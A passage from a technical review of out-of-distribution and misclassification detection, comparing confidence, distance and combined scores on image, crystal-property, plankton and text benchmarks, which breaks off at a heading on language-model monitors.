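The inputs to the score mattered much more. Suppose a score uses the distance from an image to every ImageNet class. If each distance is matched to its class, tuning can fit the weights to the fact that images in a plant dataset lie close to the class "daisy", which is useless for detecting textures. Sorting the distances from smallest to largest prevents this. With 13 weights in both cases, the inflation on ImageNet was 0.02 for sorted distances and 0.11 for unsorted ones. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.06 and 0.18. Inflation was higher with unsorted distances on all 17 networks.

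For a weighted sum, a formula predicts the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \|\Delta\|\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the shift from the average ID image to the average image of the new OOD dataset, in units of the ID data's spread, and $\theta$ is the angle between that shift and the average shift of the datasets used for fitting. In the example with aeroplanes and foxes, each shift has length 2 and the cosine is 0.28, so the separation between ID and OOD images drops from 2 standard deviations to 0.56, a loss of 1.44. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured loss. If several OOD datasets are available, a developer can use the formula to spot a risky fit before running the full test.

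Fitting on more OOD datasets reduces the problem but does not remove it. For a score that used the full unsorted list on ImageNet, the held-out AUROC rose from 0.848 with one fitting dataset to 0.901 with four. It was still rising at four, so a larger and more varied collection might help further. The study covers only two benchmarks and two kinds of fitted score, so other ways of combining scores could lose more or less.

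Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both ID and OOD images. The gap between this oracle and existing detectors probably overstates how much a better score could improve detection. Lee and Kang's weighted sum of all features is a similar classifier, and most of its advantage disappeared on a new dataset. Much of the information the oracle uses is therefore probably specific to the OOD dataset it was trained on, and no detector could use that information without examples from the same source.

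### Which reported gains are exposed

Tuning can affect the results reported for Lee and colleagues' full version of Mahalanobis distance, because it learns a separate set of layer weights for each OOD dataset. It can also affect the results for Novello and colleagues' best combinations, which they selected with images from the OOD test collections. Their own searches with other images suggested that these results were sensitive to that choice.

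Tuning on OOD images can't inflate the results of combinations that need only ID data, such as CORE, ViM and COMBOOD. NNGuide has two settings, but Krumpl and colleagues ran it without tuning either on OOD images, and it still ranked among the best detectors. The far-OOD gains of these methods are therefore more credible than similar gains from a fitted combination.

Detectors with one tuned constant, such as ReAct's clipping level, are probably safe when developers choose the constant on a designated validation dataset. Lee and Kang tested only one such constant, which sets the weight between two distance measures. They found its best value was 0.076 on the older ResNet-50 and 0.007 on the newer one, so a published setting may not suit another network even if nobody tuned it on test data.

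The held-out test doesn't measure a less visible kind of tuning, the choice of the formula itself. Researchers who try several formulas and publish the one that does best on the standard datasets have used those datasets to choose it, even if the final formula contains no fitted constant. This would help explain why SCALE and ReAct do so well on the original ResNet-50, the usual test network for new detectors, and so much worse on some networks trained with other recipes.

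## Studies that count the classifier's errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

The benchmarks in the previous section reward a detector for accepting ID inputs, even those the classifier mislabels. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs labels a photograph of a dog half hidden by a sofa as a cat. An OOD detector should accept the photograph because it comes from the same distribution as the training data, but a failure detector should flag it because the label is wrong. Both detectors should flag a photograph of an aeroplane, since neither "cat" nor "dog" can be right.

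*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) sorts inputs into correctly classified ID inputs, misclassified ID inputs and OOD inputs. An OOD detector has to separate the OOD inputs from both kinds of ID input, whereas a failure detector has to separate the correctly classified inputs from the other two groups.

A new score can improve OOD detection while making misclassified inputs harder to detect. If it ranks misclassified ID inputs higher than the old score did, its OOD AUROC rises, even if it scores the OOD inputs the same way. Xia and Bouganis found this when they compared energy with the softmax probability on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with iNaturalist as the OOD data. Energy detected OOD images better only because it gave higher scores to misclassified images. It was no better at separating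 OOD images from correctly classified ones.

### Risk, coverage and the AURC

A failure detector lets a system decline to answer, which researchers call selective classification or selective prediction (some use it in materials science too). The coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and the risk is the share of accepted inputs with a wrong label. Lowering the threshold raises the coverage and usually the risk, and the risk-coverage curve plots one against the other. The area under this curve, the AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage. For $n$ inputs, it is roughly

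$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\text{wrong labels among the } k \text{ highest-scoring inputs}}{k}$$

A lower value is better. Suppose the system receives five photographs: two cats and a dog that it labels correctly, the half-hidden dog that it calls a cat, and an aeroplane. The table lists them from most to least familiar according to two scores.

| Inputs accepted | Next photograph by distance | Risk | Next photograph by confidence | Risk |
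|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first cat | 0 | first cat | 0 |
| 2 | half-hidden dog (wrong label) | 1/2 | dog | 0 |
| 3 | dog | 1/3 | aeroplane (wrong label) | 1/3 |
| 4 | second cat | 1/4 | second cat | 1/4 |
| 5 | aeroplane (wrong label) | 2/5 | half-hidden dog (wrong label) | 2/5 |
| AURC | | 0.297 | | 0.197 |

The distance score ranks the aeroplane last, so it separates OOD from ID perfectly here, with an AUROC of 1. The confidence score ranks two of the four ID photographs above the aeroplane and two below, so its OOD AUROC is only 0.5, but it has the better AURC. The lowest possible AURC is 0.13, not zero, because two of the five labels are wrong however the detector ranks them.

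The AURC therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the ranking. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, consider this an advantage, because some methods change the classifier. ConfidNet, a small network trained to estimate how reliable a prediction is, ranked errors on CIFAR-100 better than a softmax probability averaged over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off. But the averaging also corrected some errors, so its AURC was lower (67.0 against 72.7, multiplied by 1,000 as in most papers).

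*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* avoids the AURC for the same reason and instead uses the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions. A method that improves the classifier can lower the AURC even when it is no better at finding the remaining errors. The choice of metric matters less for post-hoc scores on one fixed classifier, because the accuracy is the same for all of them.

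### Softmax against more advanced scores

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from four research fields that had mostly used separate tests: misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation. They used six image datasets and two kinds of classifier, a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The tests covered ordinary test images, corrupted images, new subclasses of known classes, and entirely new classes. In the new-class tests, they left out the ID images the classifier got wrong, so those tests measure only OOD detection.

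The next table shows the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for the Vision Transformer. Values in different rows aren't comparable, because the AURC also rises with the share of OOD images in a test.

| Training data | Test | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | new subclasses | 70.0 | 158 |
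| CIFAR-100 | new classes (CIFAR-10) | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 | new classes (house numbers) | 456 | 470 |
| iWildCam (wild animals) | ordinary images | 86.1 | 188 |

The softmax probability beat Mahalanobis distance on all 12 tests without new classes, often by a wide margin, but Mahalanobis distance did better on most of the 11 tests with new classes. The better score for a given network therefore depends on what the developer wants to detect.

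Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures, though some beat it in some tests. On ordinary images of tissue samples, a convolutional network trained with an option to abstain had an AURC of 4.1, better than the softmax baseline's 10.1. On a shifted version of the same data, its AURC was 218, worse than the baseline's 143.

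Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical problem that had made softmax look worse than it is. A very confident classifier gives many images a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, so those images can no longer be ranked. On the CIFAR-10 Vision Transformer, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers improved the softmax AURC from 3.48 to 0.95. Mahalanobis distance scored 1.48, so it would have beaten softmax at the usual 32-bit precision. They warned that the problem could affect any softmax baseline computed on a Vision Transformer, including those in OOD research. Rounding may therefore explain some of the lead that earlier studies reported for distance on transformers.

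The medical benchmark tested nine scores on six datasets, including tissue slides, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and retinal photographs. No score consistently beat softmax here either. All the networks were trained with the same regularisation so that differences in training would not distort the comparison, and part of the experiment was repeated on two other architectures. An ensemble of three networks classified more images correctly but was not consistently better at detecting its remaining errors.

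One of the nine was the trust score, a distance score that Jiang and colleagues had built to predict errors. It did well on some datasets but significantly worse than the baseline on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in feature space. The overlap is a plausible cause, since a ratio of distances to two classes isn't very informative where their examples mix, but a link across six datasets doesn't prove it.

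Softmax was still far from a reliable safeguard. It separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, but a threshold that accepted 80% of the correct predictions also accepted a large share of the errors on most datasets.

A newer comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (February 2026), adds many scores that Jaeger and colleagues did not test. It ranks the scores on a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer, with four sets of small images as training data. It uses the AURC and a variant, the AUGRC, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of accepted inputs. In the five-photograph example, the half-hidden dog in second place would add 1/5 to the sum instead of 1/2, so a single confident mistake counts for less.

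The study grouped scores that a statistical test could not tell apart. Its leading groups depend on the task.

| Task | Convolutional network | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on ID images | softmax probability, GEN | softmax probability, GEN |
| Near-OOD images | energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |
| More distant OOD images | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |

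CTM compares the direction of an input's features with a typical direction for each class. GradNorm uses the network's gradients, and the kernel PCA error measures how much of an input's features is lost in a compression fitted to the training data.

Confidence scores therefore still detect ID errors best on both architectures. The result for more distant OOD images supports using the geometry of feature space, but not distance alone, because NNGuide also uses confidence and fDBD relies on the decision boundary. The OOD tests again excluded misclassified ID images, so they don't show how well any of these scores would detect both together.

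### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, asked how many of a classifier's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They could simulate the detector's decisions because they knew which test images were OOD. They used three training sets and two architectures. The OOD images showed new classes, had changed conditions, such as greater brightness or blur, or were adversarial examples.

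When the OOD images showed new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. The errors it missed were on ID images. It caught an even smaller share for changed settings and adversarial examples, and in those tests it also rejected many OOD images that the classifier had labelled correctly. One network still got over 80% of its images right after a moderate increase in brightness, and rejecting the ones it got right would make the system less useful without making it safer.

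Even 93% is optimistic for most deployments, because the tests contained far more OOD images than a typical system would receive. Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 ID inputs wrong. If it also receives 10,000 inputs from new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. With only 100 such inputs, the detector catches 100 of 600, or 17%.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors in 54 tests, ranking them separately on how well they found OOD images and how well they found errors. The two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features of each class, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out on OOD detection. A good OOD result can therefore give a false impression of safety and lead a developer to choose the wrong detector.

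Their remedy for distance-like detectors is to leave out the training images that the network gets wrong. There are usually only a few, 127 of 50,000 in one case, but they often lie far from the rest of their class, so including them stretches the box around it. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught by a basic version of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were correct.

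### SelfChecker and DeepInfer

Software engineers have built monitors that predict errors directly. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) tried to replicate two of them, SelfChecker and DeepInfer, and added a third, Prophecy, which learns rules linking activation patterns to errors.

SelfChecker works much like a distance score that checks several layers:

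1. For each layer and class, it estimates how densely the training examples fill each part of feature space. The density at a point is high if many examples of the class lie close by.
2. For a new input, each layer votes for the class with the highest density at that point.
3. If most of the selected layers vote against the network's own label, SelfChecker raises an alarm. It selects the layers that work best on validation data.

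SelfChecker flags the half-hidden dog if the network classifies it as a cat but five of seven layers place it among the dogs. Like the trust score, SelfChecker compares the known classes with one another, so it cannot directly recognise an input that is far from all of them.

DeepInfer starts from a condition that a correct output should meet and works backwards through the network's equations to derive conditions on the input. It then counts how many of these conditions a new input violates and compares the count with thresholds from validation data.

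SelfChecker's result was reproducible on the one network its developers had published, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 80% accuracy. It caught 1,251 of 1,955 errors (64%) and wrongly flagged 239 of 8,045 correct predictions (3%). This is good evidence that nearness to the training data can help predict errors on small images. DeepInfer's published figures were reproducible for two of its four tabular datasets (diabetes and house prices) but not for the other two (bank marketing and credit).

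DeepInfer and SelfChecker could not run on each other's kind of data until Pinconschi and colleagues changed the tools' code. They then compared both tools and Prophecy by the correlation between alarms and actual errors, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On tabular data, DeepInfer averaged 0.41, SelfChecker 0.33 and Prophecy 0.31. On CIFAR-10, SelfChecker reached 0.68 and DeepInfer 0.62.

These comparisons deserve little weight, because the published tables give different error counts for the same classifier. For the CIFAR-10 network, SelfChecker's replication lists 1,955 errors and DeepInfer's results list 4,401. The study also left out the softmax probability, citing earlier work as evidence that it is unreliable. That baseline was hard to beat in the other studies, so these figures can't show whether SelfChecker's extra computation is worthwhile. On CIFAR-10, SelfChecker needed 32 minutes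 and about 40 GB of memory to analyse the training data, and another 23 minutes to check the test images.

### SIRC: keeping the softmax information

Xia and Bouganis designed a combined score for systems that must reject both ID errors and OOD inputs. They reasoned that the softmax probability already finds ID errors well, so a second score should change the ranking only when an input's features look very unusual. Their rule, softmax information retaining combination (SIRC), is

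$$C = -\big(S_1^{\max} - S_1\big)\Big(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\Big)$$

$S_1$ is a confidence score with a fixed maximum, such as the softmax probability (maximum 1). $S_2$ is a score computed from the features, such as the negative of the residual that ViM uses. The constants are computed from ID data alone, with $a$ equal to the mean of $S_2$ minus three standard deviations and $b$ equal to 1 divided by the standard deviation.

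The first bracket measures the classifier's uncertainty. The second multiplies it by a factor that stays close to 1 for ordinary features and grows quickly for very unusual ones.

| Photograph | Softmax probability | $S_2$, in standard deviations from the ID mean | Factor | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat, correct label | 0.95 | 0 | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| Unusual cat, correct label | 0.95 | −1 | 1.14 | −0.06 |
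| Half-hidden dog, wrong label | 0.60 | 0 | 1.05 | −0.42 |
| Aeroplane | 0.95 | −6 | 21.1 | −1.05 |

A threshold of −0.2 accepts both cats and rejects the other two photographs. The softmax probability alone can't separate the aeroplane from the cats. A plain sum could separate them, but it would also penalise the unusual cat more heavily and so make right labels harder to tell from wrong ones.

Multiplying the classifier's doubt changes the score very little when that doubt is almost zero. An input with a softmax probability of 0.9999999 would pass the same threshold unless its features were about 17 standard deviations below the mean. SIRC is therefore a weak defence against the near-certain predictions that Hein and colleagues proved can occur far from the training data.

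The next table gives results for the ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, averaged over five training runs and nine OOD sets. The threshold accepts 95% of correctly classified images, not 95% of all ID images as in the usual FPR95.

| Score | Kind | Misclassified ID images accepted | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | confidence | 52% | 43% |
| Energy | confidence | 70% | 35% |
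| Residual | distance | 96% | 79% |
| ViM (energy and residual) | combined | 78% | 38% |
| SIRC (softmax and residual) | combined | 52% | 35% |

The residual alone was no better than chance at finding ID errors, with an AUROC of 0.48. ViM partly shared this weakness because it uses the residual, while SIRC kept the softmax probability's ability to find errors and accepted fewer OOD images. Results on two other convolutional architectures were similar.

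SIRC raised the average OOD AUROC from 0.910 to 0.926, but about 85% of that increase came from two of the nine sets, random noise and textures. On the near-OOD set, made of ImageNet classes similar to the 200 known ones, the AUROC stayed at about 0.855.

In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) argued that applying an existing method for either task may be inadequate for doing both. They gave the joint task a firmer theoretical basis and derived new rules for combining the two kinds of score.

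### One threshold or two

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested many of these scores on ID and OOD images together, counting both ID errors and accepted OOD images as failures. It also tried a system with two thresholds, which accepts an input only if its softmax probability and a second score are both high enough.

Giving each score its own threshold prevents a high value on one from making up for a low value on the other. The wolf in the earlier example had a confidence of −2 and a nearness of 1, and it was accepted when the two were added. If the pair of thresholds is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, both can be at about −1.95, and the system rejects the wolf because its confidence is too low.

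Each cell gives the AURC multiplied by 1,000, first with near-OOD images and then with far-OOD images. The CIFAR-100 network is a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet network is DeiT-B, a transformer.

| Score | Kind | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with softmax | ImageNet, alone | ImageNet, with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | confidence | 203 / 368 | 202 / 368 | 241 / 98 | 241 / 98 |
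| Nearest neighbour | distance | 221 / 347 | 197 / 335 | 261 / 103 | 229 / 79 |
| Mahalanobis | distance | 340 / 465 | 202 / 355 | 252 / 99 | 226 / 77 |
| ViM | combined | 271 / 359 | 198 / 321 | 300 / 140 | 232 / 82 |
| SIRC (softmax and residual) | combined | 199 / 355 | 197 / 353 | 245 / 103 | 241 / 98 |

The distance scores alone did worse than softmax in seven of eight comparisons. SIRC improved on softmax for CIFAR-100 but was slightly worse on ImageNet, so its advantage on convolutional networks did not extend to this transformer. One of Narasimhan and colleagues' rules, which also uses the residual, gave almost the same results as SIRC.

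Distance was much more useful as a second check alongside softmax. On ImageNet, adding Mahalanobis distance reduced the AURC by 21% with far-OOD images and 6% with near-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, adding nearest-neighbour distance reduced it by 9% and 3%, respectively.

Those gains are upper limits, because the metric uses the test labels to pick the best pair of thresholds for every level of coverage. A second score can't make the result worse, since its threshold can always be set so low that it has no effect. In practice, a developer has to choose the thresholds in advance.

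In one experiment, Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then tested them on handwritten digits instead. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted inputs that are labelled correctly with the share of ID inputs that are accepted and labelled correctly. Softmax scored 24.4, ReAct 24.9 and the pair 26.0. The pair still scored highest, but it would have reached 31.9 with thresholds chosen on the test data. ReAct is a confidence score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the larger gains from distance would persist in the same kind of test.

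With near-OOD images, better training helped more than adding a second score. A new training recipe, SURE+, raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 81.7% and, with softmax alone, lowered the near-OOD AURC from 202 to 173. Adding nearest-neighbour distance to that network did not improve the near-OOD AURC further, but it lowered the far-OOD AURC from 314 to 253.

### How the mix of inputs changes the verdict on distance

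Whether a feature-based score is worth adding depends on how many OOD inputs a system receives. Xia and Bouganis's ResNet-50 misclassified 19% of ID images, or 1,901 in 10,000. We can use that figure and the shares in the SIRC results to calculate how many errors each detector would let through, counting accepted OOD images as errors.

| Score | Errors accepted with 100 OOD images | Errors accepted with 10,000 OOD images |
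|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1,034 | 5,316 |
| Energy | 1,362 | 4,859 |
| Residual | 1,912 | 9,731 |
| ViM | 1,523 | 5,299 |
| SIRC | 1,025 | 4,488 |

Energy becomes better than softmax only when there are more than about 4,200 OOD images for every 10,000 ID images, and ViM only above about 9,700. OOD benchmarks don't count the classifier's errors on ID images, so they favour both scores over softmax at any mix. These ratios would change with another network or other OOD images, and a stronger distance score than the residual would do better.

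A developer who mainly wants to catch wrong labels on familiar inputs should therefore start with the softmax probability, computed in 64-bit numbers. Replacing it with a distance score would usually miss more errors. Distance is worth adding as a second check if far-OOD inputs are common or especially harmful to miss, in a form that mostly preserves the softmax ranking of ordinary inputs. If the aim is to find new kinds of input, such as to collect training data for a new class, ID errors don't matter and the OOD results in the earlier sections are more relevant.

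## Tests outside image classification: materials, text and language-model monitors

Almost all the results so far come from networks that classify photographs of everyday objects. Developers also want detectors for networks that predict the properties of crystals, classify text or check a chatbot's replies. Some of these networks output no class probabilities, so they have no confidence score in the usual sense.

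### Networks that predict a property of a crystal

Materials scientists use neural networks to screen long lists of candidate crystals before they pay for simulations or laboratory work. They are looking for new compositions and structures, so OOD inputs are routine. The networks do regression, which means that they predict a number, such as the refractive index, and that number gives little sign of when the network is guessing. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, whose near-chance results came up earlier, tested 15 post-hoc detectors on graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as atoms joined by links. Each test had four steps:

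1. Choose one of five properties and one of four network architectures.
2. Split the crystals by one of 15 rules, such as whether they contain oxygen or have a cubic lattice. The larger group is ID and the smaller one is OOD.
3. Train the network on 90% of the ID group.
4. Freeze the network and score equal numbers of new ID and OOD crystals with every detector.

They dropped splits with fewer than 50 OOD crystals, which left 264 settings, and trained each network with three random seeds. The table shows seven of the detectors.

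| Detector | Mean AUROC | Median AUROC | Settings with an AUROC above 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the nearest training crystal | 0.531 | 0.507 | 13.5% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.526 | 0.505 | 13.1% |
| ASH, then nearest neighbour | 0.516 | 0.505 | 11.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.513 | 0.504 | 8.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.512 | 0.504 | 10.4% |
| ReAct, then Mahalanobis | 0.512 | 0.503 | 8.0% |
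| ViM, residual only | 0.509 | 0.503 | 8.5% |

Cosine similarity had the highest mean of the 15 detectors, and every median was within 0.01 of chance. The average FPR95 was between 93% and 95% for the 14 detectors with a published figure, compared with 95% for random guessing.

Two rows combine activation shaping with a distance measure, and neither combination helped much. ASH raised the mean AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance from 0.512 to 0.516. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.512 with ReAct's clipping and 0.513 without it, but this comparison isn't exact because the version without clipping could fit several Gaussians, while the version with clipping fitted only one.

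The benchmark is good evidence that distance scores fail on these networks, but it doesn't test combinations of distance and confidence. ASH and ReAct change a network's activations, normally before computing a confidence score. A regression network has no class logits, so Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng measured a distance on the changed activations instead. For the same reason, they used only the residual part of ViM, without its energy term. They also left out ensembles and other uncertainty estimates, which could replace confidence in regression.

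Part of the failure may come from the splits. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng warn that splitting crystals by a rule doesn't automatically produce OOD data. Highly symmetric crystals, for example, tend to lie near the centre of the training distribution. In 111 of the 264 settings, the network's average error was no higher on the OOD crystals than on the ID ones, so a detector that accepted them would have done little harm.

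Some of the other splits raised the error substantially. When the rule concerned halogens, one network's average error in the refractive index rose from 0.49 to 1.56. Across the 153 settings where the error rose, the AUROC of cosine similarity tended to be about 0.18 higher for each doubling of the ratio of OOD to ID error, but it averaged only 0.549. Two detectors also stayed within about 0.05 of chance on splits designed by another research group, so the choice of rules doesn't fully explain the result.

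The detectors were somewhat better at finding large errors, which was the task discussed in the previous section. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng measured how much the average error falls when the system rejects the most unusual crystals first. On a scale where random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1, eight detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.36 and Mahalanobis distance 0.34. This analysis used only one of the three seeds.

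### A weak detector or a missing signal

A detector can fail because it uses the features badly or because the features don't capture the difference between ID and OOD inputs. To tell these cases apart, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng trained classifiers called probes on both ID and OOD examples, as Li and colleagues did with their oracle.

Suppose a network describes each crystal with one number. The training crystals range evenly from 0 to 10, and the OOD crystals all lie between 9 and 10. Every OOD crystal has training crystals close by, so nearest-neighbour distance has an AUROC of about 0.5. A probe learns that a high number usually means OOD and reaches 0.95. If the network gave every crystal the same number, the probe's AUROC would also be 0.5.

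Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng applied two thresholds to the averages for each property. If a linear probe has an AUROC below 0.55, they call the problem an encoder bottleneck, meaning the features hold no usable signal. If the probe reaches at least 0.55 and beats the average of the 15 detectors by at least 0.05, they call it a method bottleneck, meaning the detectors are too weak. If the probe reaches 0.55 with a smaller lead, they call it "mixed".

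| Property | Linear probe | Average detector | Cosine similarity | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 | weak detectors |
| Shear modulus (resistance to change of shape) | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 | weak detectors |
| Bulk modulus (resistance to compression) | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 | no usable signal |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 | no usable signal |
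| Highest phonon (vibration) frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 | no usable signal |

Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng also report a stricter comparison, against cosine similarity, the best single detector. The probe's lead then falls to 0.03 for the refractive index and 0.04 for the shear modulus, and both properties change from "weak detectors" to "mixed". The other three labels don't change, because they depend only on the probe. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng placed them between the two groups that their five properties form, and say that other data might need different ones.

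Individual settings are clearer evidence of weak detectors than these averages. In some, the probe's AUROC was between 0.7 and 1.0 while cosine similarity's stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. To check that the probes weren't just fitting noise, the researchers shuffled the ID and OOD labels 100 times and retrained the probe each time. For the refractive index and the shear modulus, the real labels beat all 100 shuffles in 32 of 116 settings. For the other three properties, this happened at most once per seed in about 150 settings, no more than expected by chance.

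As with the oracle, some of a probe's success may be specific to the kind of OOD crystal it was trained on. A linear probe can also miss a signal, but a second probe, a small neural network, gave almost the same results.

This pattern fits the earlier argument that training discards whatever the task doesn't need. The refractive index depends strongly on which elements a crystal contains, so a network that predicts it has to keep information about composition. Splits by oxygen or halogen content gave the highest probe results, often above 0.9. The bulk modulus depends mostly on density and average bond stiffness, so a network can predict it well without keeping the details of composition. For the three properties with no usable signal, the probes stayed close to chance even when the ID and OOD crystals had very different compositions. The network had lost a difference that was present in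 the input, so a distance computed directly from the composition might work better, which Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng suggest as a next step.

### Plankton images

Post-hoc detectors did much better in another scientific field, plankton recognition, where the networks are classifiers. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) tested 22 of them on images from Daya Bay in China, using nine networks trained from scratch on 54 classes of plankton. The near-OOD images show 26 other kinds of plankton. One far-OOD group contains bubbles, particles and similar clutter from the same cameras, and the other contains seven standard datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. Each table cell gives the AUROC and the FPR95.

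| Score | Kind | Other plankton | Bubbles and particles | Standard datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | confidence | 0.944, 35% | 0.935, 37% | 0.876, 47% |
| Energy | confidence | 0.947, 24% | 0.875, 57% | 0.941, 36% |
| Nearest neighbour | distance | 0.949, 33% | 0.952, 28% | 0.981, 10% |
| Mahalanobis | distance | 0.934, 45% | 0.967, 21% | 1.000, 0% |
| Residual | distance | 0.905, 57% | 0.957, 28% | 1.000, 0% |
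| ViM (energy and residual) | combined | 0.963, 23% | 0.976, 14% | 1.000, 0% |

As on the standard benchmarks, the distance scores clearly beat confidence on far-OOD images but roughly matched or trailed it on near-OOD ones. ViM did better here than on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where it made near-OOD detection worse. On the unfamiliar plankton, it had a higher AUROC than either of the scores it combines, though its FPR95 was almost the same as energy's.

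These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Han and colleagues report each score on whichever network gave it the best AUROC on the OOD test images. Different rows therefore often come from different networks. An FPR95 of 14% can also be too high for this use, because most images from underwater cameras show clutter. With 1,000 images of clutter for every 100 of known plankton, ViM would accept about 138 images of clutter and 95 of plankton.

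The plankton results are also an exception to the earlier claim, found in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) too, that detectors do worse when all the training images come from one domain. The networks were trained on only one domain, yet Mahalanobis distance rejected practically every image from the standard datasets. These networks may have had to keep more visual detail than a network with a few easy classes because they had 54 similar classes to separate, but Han and colleagues did not test this.

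### Text classifiers

An older study, *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022), found a similar advantage for distance on text. It used three kinds of language model, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, trained to classify film reviews, newsgroup posts and questions. The OOD texts came from other datasets, most of which differ from the training texts in both topic and style. The averages cover 1,440 combinations of model, training stage, random seed and dataset. "False alarms" are ID texts that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD texts, which is the reverse of the FPR95 used elsewhere.

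| Score | Kind | AUROC, all models | False alarms, all models | AUROC, RoBERTa | False alarms, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | confidence | 0.897 | 46% | 0.914 | 39% |
| Energy | confidence | 0.899 | 45% | 0.917 | 39% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | distance | 0.938 | 20% | 0.917 | 22% |

On RoBERTa, the distance score no longer led in AUROC, and Colombo and colleagues describe the three scores as on a par. But the distance score still caused little more than half as many false alarms, so a developer who needs to catch nearly all OOD texts would have good reason to prefer it.

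The advantage depends heavily on which layer the features come from. Averaged over the three models, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.938 on the last layer, 0.812 on the average of all layers and 0.717 on the logits. Colombo and colleagues' own score, TRUSTED, works best on the average of all layers. It projects the training texts and the new text onto many random directions. For each direction, it finds the share of training texts on each side of the new text and takes the smaller one, which is 0.5 for a text in the middle and close to 0 for one at the edge. The average over all directions measures how central the new text is without assuming a Gaussian distribution. TRUSTED had an AUROC of 0.970 and a false-alarm rate of 15%.

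Scarce training data hurts Mahalanobis distance on text as it does on images. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) studies voice assistants that must recognise requests outside their known list, with as few as five training examples per type of request. It attributes the poor results of Mahalanobis distance to the covariance matrix and proposes a shrinkage estimate, which pulls the matrix towards a simpler one.

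Detectors built for image classifiers can fail badly when developers apply them to text without a classifier. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on text embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. The ID data were harmless requests to a chatbot, and the OOD data were six collections of toxic or hateful posts. Across the six collections, AUROC ranged from 0.25 to 0.61 for NNGuide and from 0.47 to 0.66 for ViM. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the toxic posts, both flagged more than 96% of the harmless requests. Ganguly and colleagues' own neighbour-based score had an AUROC of at least 0.963 on every collection and flagged between 2% and 19% of the harmless requests at the same detection rate.

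That contrast isn't a fair measure of combined scores. An embedding model doesn't assign the requests to classes, so NNGuide and ViM have no ordinary classifier confidence to use. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes more generally that many image detectors require a classifier and don't transfer easily to text. An AUROC of 0.25 also means that the score contains a signal with the wrong sign, since reversing it would give 0.75. Ganguly and colleagues' score has another advantage, because two of its four kinds of measurement compare each text with the other test texts as well as with the training data. The posts probably also differ from the chatbot requests in style, so some of the score's success may come from recognising social media posts rather than toxicity.

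### Monitors for language models

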